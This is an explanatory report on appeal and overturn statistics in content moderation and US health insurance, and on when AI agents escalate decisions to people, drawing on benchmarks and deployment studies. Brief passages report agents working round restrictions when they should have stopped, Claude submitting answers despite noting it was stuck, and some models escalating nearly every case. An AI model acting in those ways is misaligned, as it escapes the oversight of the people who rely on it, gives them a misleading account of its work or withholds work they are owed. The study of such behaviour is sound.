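Reversal rates vary widely around this average. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally on a personal website, adds up the companies' reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46% of the complaints it decided and YouTube just under 10%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes in the first place, reject more valid complaints or receive more hopeless ones. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other service, which would fit either rejecting more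 valid complaints or receiving more hopeless ones. The companies may also count complaints differently, and Trujillo and colleagues found many contradictions in these same reports.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of which it could consider. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* breaks down its decisions:

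| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after the centre reviewed the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after the centre reviewed the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these cases, but that figure includes cases they won because the platform failed to send the post, which isn't evidence that the platform judged it wrongly. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it decided on the merits.

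Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre was able to review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned only 35% of those. If it had reviewed all the default cases and overturned them at the same rate, users would have won about 42% of all cases. In Maynard's tally, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that independent bodies decided in late 2025, and default decisions may well account for much of those losses.

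People can also appeal a decision to leave a post up. The centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had kept up a post reported as hate speech, and it overturned the platform's decision in 1,006 of them, or 70%. These cases make up almost half of the centre's decisions on the merits. Without them, its overall overturn rate would be 48% instead of 59%.

Three civil society organisations that work on hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases the centre reviewed about posts left up. These organisations know the platforms' rules and presumably choose clear violations, so the 70% doesn't mean that platforms mishandle 70% of hate speech reports.

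### Denied care

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving 3.6 million unappealed. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

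KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of denials that people appealed is missing. The change from 2024 may be partly due to the method, because KFF weighted the 2025 averages by each insurer's enrolment, not by its number of requests. This gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which receives relatively few requests per member and denies an unusually high share of them.

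Figures for care after a hospital stay show how misleading an overturn rate can be. The rates below come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is their product.

| Type of care | Denials per 1,000 requests | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate | Reversals per 1,000 requests |
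|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 18% | 95% | 21 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 540 | 31% | 43% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 36% | 36% | 84 |

Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate but the fewest reversals per 1,000 requests. Anyone who ranked the three by overturn rate would look for wrong denials in nursing facilities first, even though insurers have admitted to far more wrong denials per request in the other two.

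HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the nursing facility requests in the review. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

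### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Appeals come from 20% of the 5,000 people it wrongly decided against and 1% of the other 95,000.

| | Decisions | Appeals | Decisions reversed by a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right | 95,000 | 950 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,950 | 1,000 |

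The overturn rate is 1,000 out of 1,950, or 51%, about ten times the error rate. 4,000 wrong decisions stand even though the reviewer never makes a mistake.

Now the organisation makes appealing much easier, and 60% of the people who were wronged and 10% of the others appeal. The reviewer gets 12,500 appeals and reverses 3,000, leaving only 2,000 errors. The original decisions are exactly as bad as before, but they might look better because the overturn rate has fallen to 24%. A newspaper that compared the two years by overturn rate would probably draw the wrong conclusion about both the decisions and the appeals.

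HHS OIG drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, people appealed only 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. If the two sets of figures describe similar denials, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes.

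Appeals may have corrected fewer errors than the number of reversals suggests, because a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer got the case wrong. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor sent with the appeal. The first reviewer could then have been right to refuse on the evidence available, even though the patient needed the care.

Reversals are more useful as a minimum count of errors. When a company reverses a decision on the original evidence, it concedes that the decision was wrong, so there are at least as many errors as such reversals. In the example, the 1,000 reversals mean the error rate is at least 1%. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that this minimum holds no matter who appeals. If few people do, the minimum will be far below the true rate.

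Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, give the example of a platform that aims for no more than 3% of its removals to be wrong. If it makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal, it has missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken or happened for some other reason, such as goodwill. An outsider could check this from the total numbers of removals and reversals, provided the reversals apply to those same removals. The paper is theoretical, so nobody has yet shown how often such a check would reveal that a real platform had missed its target.

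Reversals also give only a minimum number of mistakes, so a low count doesn't show that a company made few. A company can lower the count by rejecting valid appeals. Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA requires platforms to report their accuracy but doesn't define it, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions it didn't reverse after a complaint. By that definition, the organisation in the first example would be 99% accurate, although 5% of its decisions are wrong. If it rejected half of the valid appeals, its reported accuracy would rise to 99.5%.

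### Who appeals

Appealing takes time and often costs money. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a finding that the cost of appeals came to roughly half of the revenue that insurers had denied. At that rate, a clinic that cares only about its budget should drop any claim with less than an even chance of success, and some of those claims will be valid. Dropping the weaker claims also raises the overturn rate among those that are appealed.

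The poorest patients may have the most denials to contest. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households with incomes below US$30,000 and 1.02% from those with at least US$100,000. Asian, Hispanic and Black patients all had higher denial rates than white patients. Even if the poorest households appealed and won as often as the richest, they would still have about twice as many denials per claim after appeals.

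Appeal rates also depend on who made the decision. In 2024 people appealed 19.9% of CVS's Medicare Advantage denials and 1.6% of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, whose doctors may be less inclined to challenge its decisions.

Few social media disputes reach an independent body. Maynard counts about 15,000 that did in the second half of 2025, one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe charges users nothing, but it says platforms do too little to tell people that such bodies exist.

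Language is another barrier. The centre can review posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but people have to fill in its forms in one of seven languages, which don't include Slovak. A Slovak speaker who knows none of the seven needs help, for example from digiQ, a Slovak association that submits hate speech cases. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed.

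Unequal access can also distort what an organisation learns about its own mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly decides 500 claims in each of two groups, and 30% of the affected people appeal in the first group but only 6% in the second. The agency sees 150 reversals in the first group and 30 in the second, and may conclude that the first has five times as many errors. If it then concentrates its repairs there, the people less able to appeal will also benefit less from other people's appeals. The burden of proof can have the same effect, as it probably did in Robodebt, where recipients needed old payslips to clear themselves.

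### Winning too late

The original decision often stays in force while an appeal is pending. Patients who appealed the denial of a nursing facility stay waited six days on average for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a summary of the HHS OIG findings by the nursing home industry body AHCA/NCAL. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they are in hospital, so a patient who waits there for six days and wins can still lose money, and starts rehabilitation almost a week late.

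Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. If a post's daily views halve every day, it gets three quarters of its views in the first two days, so even a two-day appeal would come after most people had seen it. A decision after 65 days makes almost no difference to the post's audience, though it can still matter to the author's record. In one case, TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore a Romanian user's post and remove the strike from the account.

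That result is unusual. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently tell it how they respond. It issued more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three hate speech organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram during or after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre found violations in all 20 disputes it had reviewed so far, but several of the posts stayed up.

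### What a company does with a reversal

A successful appeal corrects one decision. To prevent similar mistakes, the company has to find and change the rule, model or instruction that caused the error, and doing so may not be in its interest.

At the rates HHS OIG found, patients appeal 18 of every 100 denied nursing facility stays and win 17, so 83 denials stand. Traditional Medicare paid an average of US$16,000 per stay in 2023, so an insurer paying the same rate would avoid about US$1.3 million on those 83 stays, less whatever it pays for other care. Some of the stays may have been unnecessary. But if most of the 83 denials were as weak as the ones patients appealed, an insurer that learned from its reversals and stopped issuing similar denials would lose money.

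KFF suggests another reason why insurers might reverse their own denials so readily. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there counts against the plan's public quality rating. The insurer may therefore prefer to concede early, especially if it expects few appeals. In 2025, the overturn rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has this automatic review. The three markets cover different patients and treatments, so independent review may explain only part of the gap.

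HHS OIG recommended that CMS fix whatever is going wrong in the first reviews of nursing facility requests, and CMS neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often. That would encourage insurers to deny more carefully, but also to reject valid appeals or discourage strong ones. In Medicare Advantage, the automatic independent review would limit such rejections. A penalty based on a random sample of denials, like the 2019 sample, would be harder to avoid because it wouldn't depend on who appealed.

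### Errors the software is sure about

Despite these weaknesses, appeals find mistakes much more efficiently than random checks do. In the first example, 1,000 of the 1,950 appealed decisions were wrong, compared with about 98 in a random sample of the same size. People who appeal do much of the searching because they have information the software lacks, such as what a joke meant or when a job ended.

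Reader reports work just as well when the software is confident. Most of the Slovak hate speech that digiQ submitted had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. If reviewers saw only the posts with middling scores, they would miss the filter's confident mistakes and the posts it never scored, but a reader who understands the slur can report both.

An organisation still needs random checks to estimate how many errors remain after appeals. But a successful appeal can help other people too if staff trace the mistake to its cause. If 40 reversals involve the same faulty rule, and that rule decided 600 cases, staff can reopen all 600, including those of people who never appealed.

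## Do AI agents escalate the right cases?

Unlike a lender's software, an AI agent built on a language model usually has no cut-offs that its users can look up. It reads the case, works out an answer and either acts on it or asks somebody, so users can discover its threshold for asking only by watching what it does.

### Eight models, four kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real decisions and outcomes. The records covered loan applications, Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or acceptable, hotel bookings that guests had kept or cancelled, and pairs of films that a viewer had rated. For each case, the model had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether the lender approved the loan.

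Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second, it chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. The percentage in the hint varied, so the researchers could see how each model's escalation rate changed as its chance of being right rose.

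All eight models escalated less when accuracy was higher, but they switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at very different accuracy levels. The table shows the accuracy at which a straight line fitted to each model's results crosses a 50% escalation rate. The last column uses the basic cost rule to calculate how many times more expensive than a review an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

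| Model | Accuracy at which it switches | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A figure over 100% means that the fitted line never gets down to 50%, so the model mostly escalated at any accuracy.

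Nobody had told the models what errors or reviews cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an organisation that uses one of these models gets its threshold without choosing it. On claims that each model gets right about 80% of the time, GPT-5-mini would decide most itself, while GPT-5-nano would send most to staff. Model size didn't predict escalation either, since the larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less. The thresholds are also only rough summaries, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

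The models did seem to detect one kind of hard case. When six of them had to predict people's choices in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, they escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference.

The researchers then left out the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, rather than asking for it directly. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint implied an accuracy of 85%, they took its estimate to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition (66%), where a condition is a group of similar cases, such as applicants with high credit scores. The method could underestimate a model's confidence if leaving out the hint made the model more cautious for some other reason.

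A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close overall but far off for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, and the actual figure was 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

The models' confidence was also largely unrelated to how often they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimated accuracy of the eight, at 97%, but still escalated most cases. Measuring a model's calibration therefore isn't enough to predict how often it will escalate.

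### Telling the model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They weighted an error four times as heavily as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold, and counted how often each model escalated below it and acted above it.

| Help given to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
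| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The top row is a harsh test, because a model can't work out the 75% target without being given the costs. The second row is a fairer test, but Qwen barely improved there. It had to reason before it could use the costs. Reasoning without the costs didn't help at all, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less.

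Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of an error by its cost and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including with different cost ratios and wordings, and with the film ratings, which the training had left out.

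But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, and it still made the right choice about 84% of the time. That figure overstates how well it judged individual cases, because some of the tests hardly depended on the case. The tests used six cost ratios from 2 to 50, with accuracy thresholds for acting that ranged from 50% to 98%. A model that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would always act at the two lowest ratios and always escalate at the other four, and it would nearly always be right at the extremes. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the individual case, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

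So the training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. In the test, a simple statistical model of thousands of past cases provided the probability. A bank could supply something similar for loans, but an agent rewriting software or arranging a trip will rarely have comparable records of past cases.

Like the basic cost rule, the test assumes a reviewer who is always right and never busy. For most of the cases, the test counted whatever the lender, the labellers or the viewer had decided as the right answer, so it couldn't show when a model was right and the lender was wrong. The model also makes only one decision, with two possible answers. By late 2026, all eight models were well behind the best available.

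### Stopping partway through a task

An agent on a longer task can escalate at any point. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, extends the cost rule to this situation, with a stronger model in place of the human reviewer and without assuming that the helper is always right. If the helper is right with probability q, an agent that has finished its work should escalate when its own chance of being right is below

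q − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs €10 and an error costs €40, an agent should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer, assuming the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%.

Escalating earlier also saves the cost of finishing the job. When €4 of work remains, the threshold rises by 4/40, or ten percentage points, back to 75%. This calculation considers only two options, escalating now or finishing alone. The agent could also work a little longer and decide when it knows more, and Shaikh's full rule includes the value of waiting.

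Shaikh proves that how much an imperfect estimate of the agent's chances of success worsens escalation decisions depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is. Improving the estimate should therefore help more than refining the escalation rule, and the worst cases are those in which the agent is confident and wrong. In a small first experiment, a coding model handed over to a larger one while writing its answer. The results confirmed two of the theory's three predictions, including that handing over partway works better than waiting for the finished answer, at the same cost.

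*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents notice that they need help. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. For example, a database task might ask about "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that reveals a missing fact only if the question is about it. An agent that guessed instead of asking would nearly always fail.

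Most of the missing facts became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but asked about 11% when it had only the task description. A system that checks for doubt once, before the agent starts, would miss most of these exceptions.

When given all the facts, the four models in the paper solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing facts, they solved 4–24%. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad questions that often missed the point. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

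Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%, compared with 4.3% for the older GPT-5.3 Codex. Some of the rise may come from a change in scoring, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but scored 24% in the paper. That 14-point difference is too small to explain most of the rise.

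The scores appear to count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which makes them look better than the results a user would get from one attempt. A score of 79.7% is compatible with a success rate of about 41% to 80% per attempt. The success rate also doesn't fall when an agent asks pointless questions, so Trinh and colleagues use a second measure that combines the share of missing facts the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that covers four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. This measure isn't available for the newest models, so their higher success rates could reflect better judgement, more questions or both.

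### The program around the model

The same model can behave very differently in different products. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools with their normal settings. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Both models score about 40% on the leaderboard, where they run in a research program whose instructions mention a knowledgeable colleague and tell the agent to ask when it can't find something out. The commercial tools had their own ways to ask questions, but some discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

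Stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking questions raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Codex responded to being told that it must ask or it would fail, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded better to being forbidden to infer the answer from existing code. An instruction that helped one product could make another worse, so a company that switches products can't assume its old instructions will still work.

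Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. In the HiL-Bench paper, Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also got a reward at the end for the share of missing facts it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

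Asking more doesn't always help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks, such as finding information or sending a job offer. Another language model played 44 different users, who put the request in their own words and answered questions. The agents met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions, but only 44% with a simulated user's version.

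Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help, as the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks where it had the full original instructions and had to take some action, the forced question lowered that share from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with new conditions that weren't part of the task.

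In 60% of the cases where the user's wording lowered the score, the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Requirements that the user never mentioned accounted for the whole loss in only 17% of these cases. Asking the user a question can fill a gap in the instructions, but it can't help an agent that carries out the right instructions badly.

The benchmark's scoring also penalized some correct escalations. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked to see a draft or take the last step personally, and the automatic check recorded a failure when the agent stopped as requested. In roughly another 10%, the agent stopped on its own. A developer who trains agents only to finish tasks could discourage both kinds of stopping. The users were simulated, and real people may leave out different things and have less patience with questions.

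### Customer service at Alibaba

A randomised experiment in customer service gives a better idea of what happens when an AI agent hands a case over to a person. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran it on its Taobao marketplace in August 2024, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Of 647 service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while handling all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

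The agent took 11,069 chats, and in 65% of them a person took over. The table compares these chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from start to finish. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5.

| How the chat went | Share | Length | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
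| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Like the rates for benefits and platforms, the 65% needs context. Alibaba sent the agent only about 6% of the chats in the study because the rest weren't standard enquiries. If the agent finished 35% of those alone, that was only about 2% of all chats. The system is also more than two years old, and a current model would probably need less help.

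The hand-overs for technical problems seem to have worked. They took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. The hand-overs for frustration came later in the chat and went badly. Workers also put less effort into them, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. Pay may also have been a reason, since workers seem to have earned a quality bonus only for chats the agent wasn't allowed to handle.

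The table may overstate the harm from a late hand-over, because the experiment assigned workers at random but not the reasons for a hand-over. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the customer and the worker, but couldn't know which customers in the other group would have been annoyed by the agent. Some of the frustrated customers might have been unhappy with a human worker too.

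Workers started nearly a fifth of the hand-overs themselves, before the software flagged anything. As at the German banks, some exceptions reached a person only because an employee was paying attention. Customers in these worker-started hand-overs were less satisfied than customers who dealt only with a person, but the drop was smaller than after hand-overs prompted by frustration.

The chats that the agent finished alone are harder to interpret. Customers gave them much lower ratings but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated. Some of these customers may instead have needed a person and given up. Checking a sample of the chats would help distinguish between these explanations.

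The agent did clearly benefit customers whose chats it didn't handle. Workers who supervised it got slightly better ratings on their other chats and finished them 1.8% faster, apparently because they had more attention to spare.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better hand-overs from a newer agent, though only in its developers' own tests. The agent questions customers of a regulated business and directs them to the right place. Its precision (the share of its hand-overs that were needed) and recall (the share of needed hand-overs that it made) both exceeded 90%.

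Such a precision figure depends on the share of cases that need a person, and some of the developers' tests used invented scenarios. Suppose half of the test cases need a person, and an agent hands over 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Its precision is 90%. If only 5% of real customers need a person, the same agent will hand over 45 who do and 95 who don't out of every 1,000 customers, and its precision will fall to 32%.

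### What people do when the agent asks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before an action (11%).

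This suggests some ability to recognise difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and the data can't show when it should have stopped but didn't. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had sometimes worked round restrictions when they should have stopped.

When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. But a user can interrupt only after noticing a problem,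 and by then the agent may have done something hard to undo.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like an override rate, that figure can't show whether users were careless, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they paid more attention to plans, though they may also have rejected them because they wanted something different.

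Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were part of a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like automation bias that grows with repetition, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

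An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It examines each action, allows those it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The 89% also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the check would block. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but some of those blocks were presumably justified.

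The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Requiring their approval for every command, as well as the check, would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, though people who saw far fewer requests might be more alert.

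## How should escalation be designed for AI agents?

AI agents share several problems with the software that decides benefit claims and loans: they can be confident and wrong, their reviewers can run out of time, and somebody has to choose what happens while a task waits. But handing an agent's work to a person is harder, because a claim needs one decision and an agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes.

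### From a case to a task

A bank's software sends a loan application to an analyst before the bank has acted on it, but an AI agent may stop with the work half finished. For example, a customer might want a refund for a broken coffee machine instead of the replacement the shop promised. The agent cancels the replacement, then finds that the refund is large enough to need approval. If the agent just waits for approval, the customer is left with neither a replacement nor a refund.

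*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes control software for agents. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the software can pause the task, escalate it, narrow what the agent may do, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back a completed step. Here the software could restore the replacement order while a person considers the refund. Getting approval before cancelling anything would be better still, since some steps can't be reversed. Tallam has tested the component that makes these decisions, but not the whole system on a benchmark with live agents.

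An agent can take several actions that are each permitted but add up to something nobody would have permitted. For example, if it may pay up to €300 without approval, it could pay €250 twice for the same order. The limit therefore has to apply to the total, so the software that enforces it has to keep track of earlier payments.

An agent may discover an exception only partway through a task, so it needs a chance to escalate before each action that could do serious harm. The HiL-Bench results suggest that a single check at the start isn't enough.

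A loan analyst works from the bank's own records, but an agent's reviewer may get only the agent's summary. If the agent failed to notice that a returned parcel was empty and its summary reads "item returned, refund due", the reviewer won't see the mistake either.

Agents may be easier to supervise in one respect, because people can undo most of their actions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that is typical, many companies could have a person approve every irreversible action. However, Claude judged each action in isolation and couldn't see the rest of the customer's system.

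### When the reviewer is fallible and busy

Shaikh's version of the cost rule allows for mistakes by the helper. With human reviewers, it makes sense to add a cost for waiting.

Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, c_l the labour cost of a review, c_d the cost of the delay and e the reviewer's error rate. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the company pays for the labour and the delay, and also bears the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, e × c_w on average. Escalating is cheaper when

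c_l + c_d + e × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (c_l + c_d)/c_w − e

Suppose an error costs 4 and a review costs 1. As before, the threshold is 75% with a perfect reviewer and 65% with one who is wrong 10% of the time. A delay that costs 0.5 lowers the second threshold to 52.5%. At these costs, a reviewer is worth consulting only if they are at least 37.5 percentage points more likely to be right than the agent. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should therefore keep the case, even though the reviewer would be right 90% of the time.

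As in Lykouris and Weng's rule for moderators, the cost of delay should rise with the length of the queue.

The reviewer's error rate also varies from case to case. People may make most of their mistakes on the cases the agent finds hard, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time overall but 30% of the time when they judge blurry photos of damaged goods. The threshold for those photos is 32.5%, so an agent with a 50% chance of being right should decide alone. A company that used the overall error rate would send the case to a person. If reviewers are wrong only 2% of the time when they can phone the customer, the threshold for those cases is 60.5%. A company can estimate these rates by giving reviewers old cases with known answers.

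The formula is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent plans to delete some customer records and is 99.9% likely to be right that nobody needs them. A mistake would cost €1 million, a review costs €10, and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time. The formula's threshold is just under 99%, so by that rule the agent should delete the records without asking.

That is bad advice, because the formula assumes that the reviewer's judgment replaces the agent's. If the reviewer can only veto the deletion, a disaster happens only when both make a mistake. Without a review, the expected loss is €1,000. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong deletions saves €500 on average. Even one who catches 5%, like Anthropic's paid testers after 50 or more permission requests, saves €50, five times the cost of the review.

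The company is also unlikely to know that the chance of being right is 99.9%, because it would need about 3,000 deletions without a mistake to support that figure. A rule that a person must approve every deletion doesn't depend on the estimate. If the agent never needs to delete records, the company can withhold permission to do so.

### Ten thousand refund requests a day

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads each request, checks the order, and either pays, refuses or escalates. The shop employs ten reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on cases and take six minutes per case, so together they can decide 600. It might plan to use 500 of those places as follows:

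| Why a person gets the case | Cases a day |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule requires it | 120 |
| The customer asks for a person | 150 |
| The agent may be wrong and the error would be costly | 130 |
| Random check of a completed case | 100 |

The random checks come after the agent has decided, so they don't count as escalations, and the escalation rate is 4%. The shop leaves 100 places free because queues grow quickly when reviewers have almost no spare time.

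**Mandatory triggers.** Fixed rules can catch cases in which the agent is confident but wrong, as the Robodebt software was. The shop could require a person to be involved when refunds total more than €300, when there are signs of a stolen account, or when anyone reports an injury. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists large refunds as a reason to involve a person and recommends a hand-over after repeated failures, such as several unsuccessful attempts to understand what a customer wants. A rule that escalated every irreversible action wouldn't work here, because the shop may be unable to recover any refund it has paid and would have to send them all to a reviewer.

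The payment system should enforce the €300 limit, because an agent might ignore or misread an instruction to stay within it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends this kind of built-in control for higher-risk actions.

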